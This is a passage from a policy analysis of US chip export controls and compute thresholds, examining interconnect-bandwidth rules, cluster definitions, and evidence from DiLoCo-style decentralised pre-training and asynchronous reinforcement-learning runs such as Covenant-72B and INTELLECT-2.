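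The 2022 rule controlled a chip only if it had both fast arithmetic and fast links, so slow links could exempt it. Under the bills, fast links can bring a chip under control, but a chip with enough arithmetic or memory bandwidth is controlled however slow its links are. Only the 2022 rule is a precedent for leaving chips out of a total because they lack fast links.

Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit the previous rule. After the government restricted the chip, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and orders it could not cancel. By the end of July 2025, the government had signalled that it might allow the sales after all, Fortune reported in August.

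### The January 2026 rule

In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for certain chips going to China and began judging applications case by case. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies this treatment to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. BIS gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

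This rule doesn't cap interconnect bandwidth, but the exporter must state it in the application, along with TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and power use. An independent laboratory in the United States must then test samples from each shipment and confirm that the chips don't exceed the stated figures.

BIS defines a chip's interconnect bandwidth as the total across all its inputs and outputs, in both directions. The total includes the bus to the rest of the computer but excludes connections to other chips in the same package. An exporter would therefore report 1,028 GB/s for an H200 (900 for NVLink plus 128 for PCIe) without having to list the two separately.

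The total doesn't distinguish scale-up links from network ports. Intel's Gaudi 2, for example, uses the same kind of Ethernet port for both. In a standard server, 21 of each chip's 24 ports connect to the other seven chips and three connect to the outside network, but the definition treats all 24 alike. The total also doesn't show how many chips a link can reach, so the H200's PCIe card and SXM module would have the same figure.

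An analyst could use these declarations to check a datasheet, or subtract the PCIe share and apply the speed test. They would not be enough to apply the domain test or the installation test.

Another proposal in Congress, a June 2026 amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would require reports on the interconnect bandwidth (link speed), processing power, memory and energy efficiency of leading Chinese AI chips.

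BIS also made it hard to design another special chip for China. The new policy covers only products that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. It limits exports of each product to half of what its maker has shipped to American customers, so a chip made only for China would have an allowance of zero.

Few chips have gone to China under the policy. Nvidia (2026) reported that it had licences for small numbers of H200s but that the Chinese government had restricted the sales. Shipments to China made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Nvidia also has to pay a 25 per cent tariff on each H200 that enters the United States for testing.

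### Definitions of a cluster

A second group of rules covers whole clusters, and so resembles the installation test. BIS has had one such rule since 2022, which defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations per second, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,200 cubic metres). About 1,500 H100s reach the 64-bit threshold, and about 2,200 L40S cards reach the 32-bit one. The L40S lacks NVLink, but that doesn't affect whether a system meets the definition.

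The BIS definition of a supercomputer doesn't specify a link speed. When a company asked whether the type of connection mattered, BIS replied that supercomputers typically have thousands of processor cores in one location, joined by a high-speed network such as InfiniBand or Ethernet. It added that computers connected over long distances through the internet don't qualify.

Another company pointed out that a Chinese computer centre might be below the threshold when it buys equipment and expand later, and the seller would have no way of knowing. BIS answered that it expects sellers to assess the information they receive in the normal course of business, and does not expect them to get a statement from every computer user in China. The node form of the exclusion has the same problem.

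President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to report any cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training, if its machines were in one data centre and connected by a network of more than 100 Gb/s. Two machines could count as connected through a third. In September 2024, BIS proposed a detailed reporting rule that would have raised the network speed threshold to 300 Gb/s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had finalised the rule.

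About 50,000 H100s would reach the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second at their 8-bit speed, or about 100,000 at their 16-bit speed. The order didn't specify which speed to use. At 8 bits, about 80 of Nvidia's current 72-GPU racks would reach the threshold.

The link speed in the order applies to the network between machines, not to the connections between chips inside each machine. A server of L40S cards and a server of H100s would each count in proportion to its arithmetic speed. Neither the order nor the proposed rule would have supported excluding cards because they lack NVLink.

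Owners could also avoid a network threshold by using slower connections. How much this would slow training depends on whether the threshold applies to each connection or to a server's connections added together, which the order didn't specify. In the earlier example, 16,384 H100s train Llama 3.1-405B in eight-GPU servers, with no overlap between computing and communication. Halving each GPU's network connection from 400 to 200 Gb/s would bring every connection below 300 Gb/s and slow training by only about 4 per cent. If the threshold applied to the server's total, each GPU could have no more than 37.5 Gb/s, and training would slow by about 40 per cent. Training a mixture-of-experts model that sends expert traffic across the network would slow more in both cases.

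A slow network could take a cluster out of the executive order's rule, but it would not exempt chips in one building from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The treaty covers any cluster above 16 H100e, and treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between servers exceed 25 Gb/s in total, or if they are networked to work together. Thirty-three RTX PRO 6000 cards in an office would exceed the threshold.

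### Splitting compute into small pools

Any size threshold gives owners a reason to stay below it. A developer could split its chips among several sites, each below the threshold, and use low-communication training to train one model across them. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank deposits so that each is too small to report. The 16,000 H100s that trained Llama 3.1-405B could be split into a thousand pools of 16. The executive order would not have given the developer a reason to split them, because all 16,000 together were below its threshold.

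Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation trains a model across several clusters it controls, from decentralised training, in which many participants contribute hardware to a shared run. Policy discussions often confuse the two. A regulator could address distributed training by adding up all the chips that one company owns or rents. That wouldn't work for decentralised training, because no single company has enough chips to pass the threshold. Decentralised runs would also be harder to detect and shut down.

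They reply that controls on the chips themselves remain useful, because splitting a training run across sites doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs, and any loss of efficiency increases that number. A country that can't import enough chips doesn't gain any by spreading the ones it has over more sites.

The reply holds only for chips that the controls cover. Export rules don't affect chips people already own, and they don't limit sales within the United States or to most of its allies. BIS also exempts many consumer cards, which volunteers are especially likely to contribute to a decentralised run. Rahman concludes from a modelling study that thresholds on a cluster's compute alone leave a gap, and that adding a memory threshold would narrow it.

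### Chips that only work in a fixed group

In 2023, BIS raised another possibility, now usually called a fixed set, in which hardware would let a group of accelerators communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group. BIS gave the example of a group of up to 256 accelerators, with their processors and network cards, whose communication with the outside would be capped at 1 GB/s in at least one direction. Limiting one direction could be enough to hinder training, because chips that combine gradients must both send and receive.

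Each device in the group would hold a secret key in tamper-proof circuitry and use it to prove its identity to the others. Makers could then sell such products without the usual licence, since buyers could train small and medium models on them but not the largest. BIS asked for designs that would be hard to circumvent, and for estimates of their cost, timing and likely demand. The January 2026 rule contains no such exemption.

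The 1 GB/s limit would rule out ordinary data parallelism for a large model. If each set held one replica of Llama 3.1-405B, it would have to send about 1,600 gigabytes after every training step, which would take 27 minutes, while computing the step takes only seconds. But if low-communication training cut this traffic a thousandfold, as Kryś and colleagues estimate it can, sending the data would take an average of less than two seconds per step. Fixed sets would therefore prevent training across sets only to the extent that these methods fall short.

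A limit on the number of chips also weakens as chips improve. At 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, 256 H100s could perform about 8 × 10²³ operations in three months, a fiftieth of the compute used for Llama 3.1-405B. The same number of Rubin GPUs could perform about four times as many operations, nearly enough to repeat DeepSeek-V3's pre-training. A limit set in H100e would avoid this problem.

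Fixed sets would give analysts a firmer, physical reason to apply the node form of the exclusion, because a buyer could not connect working fixed sets to each other at high speed, as they could with ordinary small servers.

### A licensing line and a measure of compute

Export licensing officials have to make a yes-or-no decision about a product before anyone knows how its buyer will use it. They have to weigh the sales they would block against the harm they might prevent, and they need a test that sellers can apply from a datasheet. They can accept a crude threshold if it stops the most worrying sales, and they can change it when a company finds a way around it, as BIS did about a year after the first rule.

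A measure of compute has to add up chips on both sides of any link-speed threshold. If it counts chips above the threshold in full and chips below it as zero, a small difference in speed can produce a large error. For example, a threshold of 300 GB/s one way would count each H100 as one H100e and each H800 or A800 as zero, even though DeepSeek trained a leading model on H800s.

Nvidia's designs for China show how quickly such errors can grow. Nvidia slowed the links on the A800 and H800 but kept their arithmetic speed. It then cut arithmetic speed on the H20 but kept the links, and it slowed the memory on the RTX Pro 6000D. Each time, it reduced whatever the government was measuring by as little as it could. A threshold gives companies a reason to make chips that fall just below it, so such chips are likely to be common.

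A total used only for research would give chipmakers little reason to respond. But if governments attached duties such as registration or inspection to the chips in that total, buyers who wanted to avoid those duties would have a reason to prefer cards without scale-up links. The measured coverage share could then stay high while more of the world's compute shifted to cards that aren't counted.

BIS has had to add up compute as well as classify chips. Its 2026 rule caps exports to China at half the total TPP that a product's maker has shipped to American customers. The rule does not adjust that total for links.

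## Can small, poorly connected nodes pre-train a frontier model together?

Small nodes have pre-trained a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections, using about a four-thousandth of the compute of today's largest runs. The nodes rarely exchanged data, but each contained eight GPUs made for NVLink servers. Cards without fast links need other methods, which researchers have tried only on models with up to about 8 billion parameters.

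### How DiLoCo works

In ordinary data parallelism, replicas exchange gradients after every training step. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a less demanding method, DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"). Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, describe its cycle:

1. All replicas start from the same shared parameters.
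2. Each replica trains alone for H steps on its own share of the text. In these inner steps it normally uses AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser.
3. Each replica subtracts its new parameters from the shared ones it started with. The difference, known as the outer gradient, records how far the replica has moved.
4. The replicas average their outer gradients.
5. A second optimiser, the outer one, uses the average to update the shared parameters. It normally has momentum, so part of each earlier update carries over into the next.
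6. Every replica copies the updated parameters and starts another H steps.

Each synchronisation transfers as much data as one gradient exchange in data parallelism, but happens only once every H steps, so total traffic falls by a factor of H. But replicas drift apart between synchronisations. Charles and colleagues found that synchronising less often tends to raise the model's loss (its error in predicting text it hasn't seen), though less so for larger models. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the original tests ran up to 500 inner steps between synchronisations with only a small drop in performance.

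### A 70-billion-parameter example

Suppose each replica has 70 billion parameters and runs on 14 H100s. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, the chips need about 30 seconds for a step of 393,000 tokens. With 16-bit values, one update is 140 GB. In an all-reduce among many replicas, each replica sends nearly twice that, or about 280 GB.

| How the replicas synchronise | Average bandwidth per replica |
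|---|---|
| Every step, 16-bit values | 75 Gbit/s |
| Every 100 steps, 16-bit values | 0.75 Gbit/s |
| Every 100 steps, 4-bit values | 0.19 Gbit/s |

The last figure is about three times the 60 Mb/s that Epoch AI gives as a typical consumer upload speed, so a good business connection would be enough.

DiLoCo doesn't make the replica smaller. At 16 bytes per parameter, the training state takes 1,120 GB, which fills all fourteen 80 GB chips before they store any activations. These chips must still work together on every step. If they split the training state between them, each chip must fetch the parameters twice and pass on gradients once per step, which requires roughly 100 Gbit/s per chip. PCIe or a fast data-centre network could carry that, but an internet connection could not.

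The smallest useful node therefore grows with the model. An eight-GPU H100 server has 640 GB of memory, enough for the training state of a 40-billion-parameter model. Each replica of Meituan's LongCat-2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, would need at least 320 H100s, or 40 such servers.

DiLoCo weakens the case for leaving out small nodes, if each node can hold a whole replica of the model. It doesn't help chips without scale-up links, because it doesn't change how the chips inside a node communicate.

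### Sending smaller updates without stopping

The bandwidths in the example are averages, but in the original version of DiLoCo, replicas stop training while they synchronise. To finish synchronising in 30 seconds, the replica in the example would still need 75 Gbit/s.

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, made three changes to reduce this peak. First, they divided the model into fragments of several layers each and synchronised the fragments at different times. With two fragments and H = 100, the first might synchronise at steps 100 and 200 and the second at steps 150 and 250. Second, replicas kept training while a fragment was in transit and merged the result a few steps later. Third, they sent each value in 4 bits, one for its sign and three for its approximate size.

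Douillard and colleagues simulated training models with 1 billion to 100 billion parameters. With 1 to 5 Gbit/s between sites, replicas using their method could spend 95 per cent of their time computing, while data parallelism needed 100 to 300 Gbit/s to do the same. They also trained smaller models on two replicas and reported similar quality to data parallelism.

DiLoCo stores two extra values for each parameter, a shared copy of the parameter and the outer optimiser's momentum, which by one estimate adds two-thirds to the memory needed. If the model is synchronised in fragments, most of this data can stay in the server's main memory, and the extra memory needed on the chips is about 2 per cent for a 100-billion-parameter model.

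Dividing the model into fragments also seems to keep training stable. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes two 1.5-billion-parameter runs that kept training during synchronisation but exchanged the whole model at once. Both failed after roughly 500 to 900 steps.

Replicas can save more bandwidth by sending only the largest entries of each update. In a technique called error feedback, each replica stores what it leaves out and adds it to its next update, so small changes are eventually sent. The 72-billion-parameter run described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used this method. Each node sent the 64 largest values from every block of 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. That is 896 bits per block, compared with 131,072 bits for 32-bit numbers, a 146-fold reduction, or 73-fold compared with 16-bit numbers.

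Using fewer bits without these precautions can ruin a model. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, reports that 4-bit updates raised a 2-billion-parameter model's loss by 0.09 per cent, while 2-bit updates raised it by 32 per cent. Covenant-72B's 2-bit values probably worked because of error feedback.

### What extra replicas cost

Charles and colleagues measured how the number of replicas affects quality by training models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with one to eight replicas. They tuned the settings for each combination and used the results to choose settings for models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters. The table compares DiLoCo's loss with that of data parallelism on the same amount of text.

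| Parameters | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas | Extra compute to close the gap at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million | +0.5% | +1.5% | +3.1% | 90% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% | 42% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% | 25% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested | |

The last column is calculated from their results. In their data-parallel runs, loss was proportional to N^−0.0953, where N is the number of parameters. They increased the training text in proportion to N, so compute grew with N². Loss therefore falls slowly as compute grows, and closing a 1.1 per cent gap in loss takes 25 per cent more compute.

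Epoch AI used the same experiments to estimate that going from one replica to eight requires about 1.5 times the compute. Charles and colleagues fitted a formula to all their DiLoCo runs, in which loss is proportional to N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116 for a model with N parameters trained on M replicas. Their formula gives a factor of about 1.6. Both figures may be too high for large models, because the formula assumes the same penalty at every size, while the measured penalty shrank as models grew.

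It is unclear whether the penalty keeps shrinking as models grow. Charles and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each number of replicas, and the curves implied that four replicas would beat data parallelism above roughly 4 billion parameters. But by their reported losses, four replicas had a loss 0.26 per cent higher than data parallelism at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.27 per cent higher at 4 billion and 0.29 per cent higher at 10 billion. The gap had stopped shrinking, though imperfect settings for the two largest models could explain that.

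Extrapolating to many nodes is much riskier, because no experiment in the study had more than eight replicas. For ten replicas, Epoch AI's estimate and the fitted formula give penalties of 1.6 to 1.7 times. For 10,000 nodes, Epoch AI's estimate rises to sixfold, while the formula gives nearly ninefold.

### Splitting one replica over slow links

Chips without fast links can split one copy of a model between them through pipeline parallelism, which sends much less data than other ways of dividing it. Epoch AI describes SWARM, a 2023 method in which nodes on slow networks each handle some of the layers. It works better for larger models, because the data passed between nodes grows in proportion to the model's width, while the computation grows roughly with the square of the width.

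In the 70-billion-parameter example, suppose each of the 14 chips holds a few layers and the model has a width of 8,192, the same as Covenant-72B. At two bytes per value, a chip in the middle of the pipeline sends about 13 GB per step, or 3.4 Gbit/s. With 192 sequences per step and the simple schedule described earlier, the chips would be idle about 6 per cent of the time. Cards in one building could therefore form a replica over ordinary 10 Gbit/s Ethernet, without NVLink or compression. Holding the same training state would take at least 24 L40S cards.

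Cards in different homes or offices would have to compress this traffic. One approach limits most of the information in the activations to a small set of directions, so a chip can send far fewer numbers for each token. The receiving chip adds back the part that depends only on which token it is. Pluralis Research, a decentralised training company, used this approach to train a model with 8 billion parameters and, on volunteers' hardware, one with 7.5 billion. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes the volunteer run as pipeline-parallel and based on SWARM.

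In *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs*, Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) combined compressed pipelines with the version of DiLoCo used for Covenant-72B. They trained a 512-million-parameter model with eight replicas, each split into four stages. The table shows how much the model's loss rose and the upload speed that the same compression would require in the 70-billion-parameter example.

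| Compression between stages | Upload speed in the example | Loss, all replicas compressed | Loss, half compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,400 Mb/s | Baseline | Baseline |
| 8-fold | 430 Mb/s | +3.8% | +3.3% |
| 24-fold | 143 Mb/s | +5.8% | +5.4% |
| 96-fold | 36 Mb/s | +8.1% | +7.4% |
| 768-fold | 4 Mb/s | +12.4% | +9.8% |

Only the last two of these settings would fit within a typical consumer's 60 Mb/s upload. If loss fell with compute as it did for Charles and colleagues, closing even the 3.8 per cent gap would take about 2.3 times the compute. The true figure may be lower, since Obeidi and colleagues closed about half the gap by training on 20 per cent more text.

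The penalty might also grow with model size. At 1 billion parameters, 8-fold compression raised the loss by 5.9 per cent, though the settings differed. Obeidi and colleagues also report that a 70-billion-parameter model trained over links of 100 Mb/s to 1 Gb/s could spend more than 97 per cent of its time computing, but that figure comes from a simulation and doesn't measure the quality of the trained model.

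In a half-compressed run, servers with fast links each train a full replica of the model, while each group of poorly connected cards shares one. Cards excluded for lacking fast links could therefore contribute to a run whose other chips all count. The evidence so far is limited to small models.

### Two runs over the internet

INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B are the best-documented large runs over the internet:

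| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion |
| Training text | 1 trillion tokens | 1.1 trillion tokens |
| Compute (operations) | 6 × 10²² | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Nodes at one time | Up to 14, with eight H100s each | Up to 20, with at least eight B200s each |
| Inner steps per round | 100 | 30 |
| Values sent | All, at 8 bits | Largest 1.6 per cent, at 2 bits |
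| Computing time per round | 38 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Communication time per round | 8.3 minutes | 70 seconds |
| Score on MMLU | 32.7% | 67.1% |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, on which guessing scores 25 per cent. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model trained over the internet on 1.2 trillion tokens, scored 24.2 per cent in the same comparison.

Covenant-72B did about as well as conventionally trained models from a few years earlier. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on nearly twice as much text and released in 2023, scored 65.6 per cent on MMLU. Llama 2 beat Covenant-72B on some other tests, such as HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a passage (84.3 against 80.6 per cent). Lidin and colleagues point out that the models' training data also differed, so the scores don't isolate the effect of slow connections.

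Anyone with suitable hardware could join the Covenant-72B run. A validator tested whether each node's update improved the model on samples of text, then chose which updates to use. The system rewarded useful contributions. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with an average of 17 per round.

The run's reported communication time of 70 seconds is hard to reconcile with the stated connection speeds. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 500 Mb/s for downloads and 110 Mb/s for uploads. At the published compression, one node's update is about 2 GB, and each node downloads updates from up to 19 others. That would take about ten minutes at 500 Mb/s, and finishing in 70 seconds would require more than 4 Gb/s. The limits may have applied to each GPU separately. If they applied to the whole node, nodes would have spent only about two-thirds of their time computing, instead of the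 reported 94.5 per cent.

This way of exchanging updates also doesn't suit thousands of nodes, because each node downloads more as others join. With 1,000 nodes, each would need nearly nine hours to download a round's updates at 500 Mb/s. *SPICE* (2026) describes a newer method in which nodes exchange small parts of their updates with selected peers, which limits both the traffic and the loss of quality as replicas are added.

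Covenant-72B is strong evidence against the node form of the exclusion, at least for models of that size. Each node had roughly 18 H100e of compute, and an analyst who excluded chips sold in single servers would have missed all of the run's compute. The run is not evidence against the link form, because the B200s in each server could exchange data over NVLink.

### One company with several large sites

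A company that joins its own data centres by fibre has an easier task than volunteers. It needs only a few replicas, so the penalty for adding replicas is small. Each site can hold a very large model, and the company can reserve bandwidth between sites and trust every participant.

Google's Decoupled DiLoCo is designed for this setting and for hardware failures. Each replica of the model trains without waiting for the others, so if one fails, the rest continue. A central program on ordinary processors collects fragments from the replicas that are ready, waits briefly for slower ones, and gives more weight to replicas that have processed more text. Hardware failures are frequent in large clusters, and *Agora* (2026) notes that Meta's training of Llama 3.1-405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days.

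*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports training a 9-billion-parameter model with eight replicas. The model averaged 68.0 per cent on text benchmarks, against 67.8 for one trained with data parallelism, and 55.3 against 56.2 on image benchmarks. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, Decoupled DiLoCo did useful work 88 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for data parallelism.

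The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight replicas spread across the United States. Training was about as fast as with all replicas in one data centre, while data parallelism over the same connections was more than ten times slower. The team calls this comparison somewhat contrived, because a company planning such a run would reserve more bandwidth. Results also vary between versions of DiLoCo, and the paper cites a separate 2025 study in which one version produced a worse model than data parallelism.

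Long-distance fibre has ample capacity for these updates. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated four sites that exchange updates through a hub. At 5 bits per value, one wavelength of light in a 1,000-kilometre fibre could carry about 158 billion values per second. An update for a 70-billion-parameter model would cross in under half a second, and one for LongCat-2.0 in about ten seconds. Reddy also found that the link could be down for 2 per cent of rounds with little effect on training.

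The estimate of carrying capacity is more reliable than the estimates of what training can tolerate. Reddy derived the 5-bit and 2 per cent figures from a network with only 22,000 parameters. The language-model tests covered only early training or short fine-tuning, in models of up to 1 billion parameters.

The exclusion makes little difference for a company like this. Its chips have fast links and are in large clusters, so an analyst would count them under either form.

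### Whether volunteers can gather enough compute

Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that frontier training over the internet was probably feasible, but that networks of small contributors were unlikely to gather enough compute for it this decade. The runs it surveyed had used roughly 1,000 times less compute than the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4.

The case for feasibility extrapolates from the INTELLECT-1 training run. Epoch AI estimates that using 4-bit values and sending only a quarter of them would allow a model eight times as large, which would need 64 times the compute. Continuing to train while the nodes synchronise could double the model's size again and quadruple the compute. Together these steps would bring the run to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, less than half the compute of Llama 3.1-405B and less than a hundredth of that of today's largest runs. Reaching the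 frontier would therefore take further improvements, which Epoch AI expects but hasn't calculated the effect of.

Memory is another obstacle. The model in this calculation would have about 160 billion parameters, and its training state would fill 32 H100s. INTELLECT-1's nodes had eight each, so the nodes would have to be larger, or several would have to share each replica.

Epoch AI used two precedents to estimate how much compute a network of small, poorly connected nodes could gather. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers' computers simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that speed, a network could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. Bitcoin's network has about $30 billion of equipment, and AI hardware of the same value could train a model with about 3 × 10²⁷ operations. But Bitcoin miners get paid, so an AI network of that size would need a comparable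 source of money.

The compute used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI judged that such runs could grow 50- to 5,000-fold, and that growth could continue at its current pace for three to six years. But at 20-fold a year, even 5,000-fold growth takes less than three years, so decentralised runs would reach that limit well before they caught up. This supports Epoch AI's overall conclusion.

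Covenant-72B, published in March 2026, doesn't continue the trend. Lidin and colleagues called it the largest run of its kind in both compute and model size, but its 4.8 × 10²³ operations are within the range Epoch AI gave for earlier runs. Twenty-fold growth from the top of that range would have meant a run of about 10²⁵ operations by December 2026. *Agora*, from July 2026, describes another open system for pre-training over the internet, so Covenant-72B may no longer be the largest. If it is still the largest, and today's largest runs of any kind use about 2 × 10²⁷ operations, the gap between them has widened to roughly 4,000-fold.

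The network behind Covenant-72B also seems to have been smaller than Epoch AI thought. Epoch AI estimated its effective speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. The batch sizes, round times and average number of nodes in *Covenant-72B* imply a speed of about 7 × 10¹⁶, roughly 4,000 times slower than the same data centre.

### One owner with many small pools

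Epoch AI's forecast doesn't cover an owner who already has enough chips and keeps them in many small pools, for example to stay below a registration threshold. Such an owner doesn't have to recruit anyone.

In the earlier example, the 16,000 H100s that trained Llama 3.1-405B became a thousand pools of 16. A pool has 1,280 GB of memory and the model's training state needs 6,480 GB, so at least six pools would have to share each replica, leaving the owner with about 160 replicas. If the six pools divided the layers among them, a pool holding middle layers would upload about 8 Gbit/s without compression, and a company could rent a connection that fast. Extrapolating from the tests with up to eight replicas suggests that training would need roughly three times as much compute for the same quality. An owner willing to run the chips for three times as long could therefore train the model in pools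 that the node form would leave out.

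## Does reinforcement learning need fast links between all its chips?

The case for excluding chips without fast links rests mostly on pre-training, in which the chips that jointly run one copy of the model exchange data throughout every step. Developers then usually improve the model with reinforcement learning (RL), in which it attempts problems and learns from its scores. Most of the computing in RL goes into generating the attempts, which separate servers can do with little communication.

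### What the chips exchange

Developers often divide the chips into two groups, one that generates attempts and one that updates the model. A typical step works like this:

1. The generating chips write several attempts at each problem.
2. A program scores the attempts, for example by checking a mathematical answer or running tests on code.
3. The updating chips compare each score with the average for the same problem. They then adjust the model's weights (its parameters) to make above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely.
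4. The generating chips receive the new weights and start another batch.

Suppose four of 16 attempts at a problem are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Subtracting the average score of 0.25 gives each right attempt +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

The chips that update the model do much the same work as in pre-training, so they benefit from fast links in the same way. A chip that generates outputs only has to exchange data with the chips that share its copy of the model, and a small enough model fits on one chip.

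Far more data flows to the generating chips than from them. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 GB at 16 bits per parameter, and every copy needs the new weights. All the generating chips together send back only about 160 MB for 4,096 attempts averaging 10,000 tokens, at four bytes per token. Over a 100 Mb/s home connection, sending the attempts would take 13 seconds and sending one set of weights would take 85 minutes.

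### Learning from slightly old weights

In asynchronous RL, the generating chips keep producing outputs with an older version of the model while the new weights transfer. A slow connection therefore need not leave them idle, as it would if they had to wait for every update. Epoch AI estimates that the older version is usually two to five steps behind.

An older version's attempts are still useful because their scores remain valid and the updating chips can correct for the difference between versions. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes one such correction. It divides the probability the current model assigns to each token by the probability assigned by the version that generated it. This ratio determines how much the token counts, and tokens with a ratio below 0.5 or above 5 are ignored.

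In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the lag on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With a lag of up to four steps, the model's scores rose as quickly as in ordinary synchronous training.

### INTELLECT-2 and INTELLECT-3

Both models come from Prime Intellect, the start-up behind INTELLECT-1. It made INTELLECT-2 by using RL to improve QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model. Volunteers around the world generated the attempts on their own hardware, and a central cluster updated the weights.

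Sending the weights to all the nodes took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 Mb/s. The central cluster needed 21 or 22 minutes to process each batch, so the transfer could happen during that time, and Jaghouar and colleagues report that the cluster's GPUs were seldom idle. The generating nodes used 4 to 4.5 times as much compute as the central cluster, or about 80 per cent of the total, partly because the system discarded problems on which every attempt got the same score and generated more attempts to replace them.

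The gains in quality were small. INTELLECT-2 scored 78.8 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 76.6 for QwQ-32B, but it was slightly worse at following instructions. Kryś and colleagues cite outside tests in which it seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B overall, though they say the decentralised set-up may not have been the cause. The run shows that the logistics work, but it provides little evidence of how much a model can gain from decentralised RL, because QwQ-32B had already been through extensive RL.

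INTELLECT-3 is a larger mixture-of-experts model, with 106 billion parameters. Prime Intellect trained it in one cluster of 512 H200s, starting from a model by the Chinese developer Z.ai. It scored 90.8 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 84.6 for Z.ai's own finished version.

The RL stage used 60 eight-GPU servers, 16 for updating the model and 44 for generating attempts. Senghaas and colleagues first coordinated the generating servers with standard software, but adding servers soon stopped increasing output. When they ran each server independently, output rose in proportion to the number of servers. They also sent new weights to the servers during attempts, so several versions of the model could write parts of the same attempt. Without these mid-attempt updates, each step took more than twice as long.

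The generating servers could probably have been at another site. The weights are 212 GB at 16 bits, and a step took about 1,500 seconds, so a 1.2 Gb/s connection could have delivered them within one step. But NVLink still connected the eight GPUs within each server.

### Sending only the weights that change

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99 per cent of 16-bit weights stay exactly the same in one RL step. Most changes are lost to rounding, because the 16-bit format used can't represent a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size. A weight of 0.01 must move by about 0.00004 before its stored value changes, but a typical step moves it by about 0.000003. The chips that update the weights keep more precise copies, so small changes add up over many steps.

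The generating chips therefore need to receive only the few values that changed, and they end up with exactly the same weights as after a full update. In runs over the public internet, sending only those values cut the average update for a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 GB to 108 MB. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar hundredfold reduction. With that reduction, a 32-billion-parameter update would cross the home connection in under a minute.

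Miahi and Belilovsky also split the weight updates among four workers that synchronised through a version of DiLoCo. Models with up to 7 billion parameters learned about as well as with standard DiLoCo. The workers had to synchronise every four or eight steps, far more often than in pre-training, because otherwise the model's attempts would be generated with outdated weights.

### Generating attempts on cheaper chips

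To write each new token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, along with stored data about the text so far. Generation therefore usually depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. For this reason, *AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) generated attempts on H20s, which have fast memory and slow arithmetic, and updated the weights on H800s. For the same budget, the mixed cluster was 1.31 to 1.5 times as fast as one with only H800s, on models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

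The reported prices and costs per token imply that an H20 generated tokens about 95 per cent as fast as an H800 but was only a ninth as fast at updating the model. In one comparison, eight H800s and 24 H20s together matched 24 H800s at 32 per cent lower cost. The connection between the two types of chip in the mixed setup carried only 1.5 GB/s, and sending new weights took about 14 per cent of the time.

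These results may overstate the H20's performance relative to the H800. Yan and colleagues list the H800's memory bandwidth as 2 TB/s, but another version of the chip has 3.35 TB/s and would generate faster. Both chips also have NVLink, so the experiment tests cheap chips but not chips without fast links. It does confirm that H100e greatly understates the H20's value for generation.

Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing cards without fast links in *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators*. They generated attempts on three kinds of chip, including the Chinese company Iluvatar's BI-V150, whose connection is about as fast as the L40S's PCIe Gen4.

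| | BI-V150 | Ascend A910X | H800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 96 | 313 | 989 |
| Memory (GB) | 32 | 64 | 80 |
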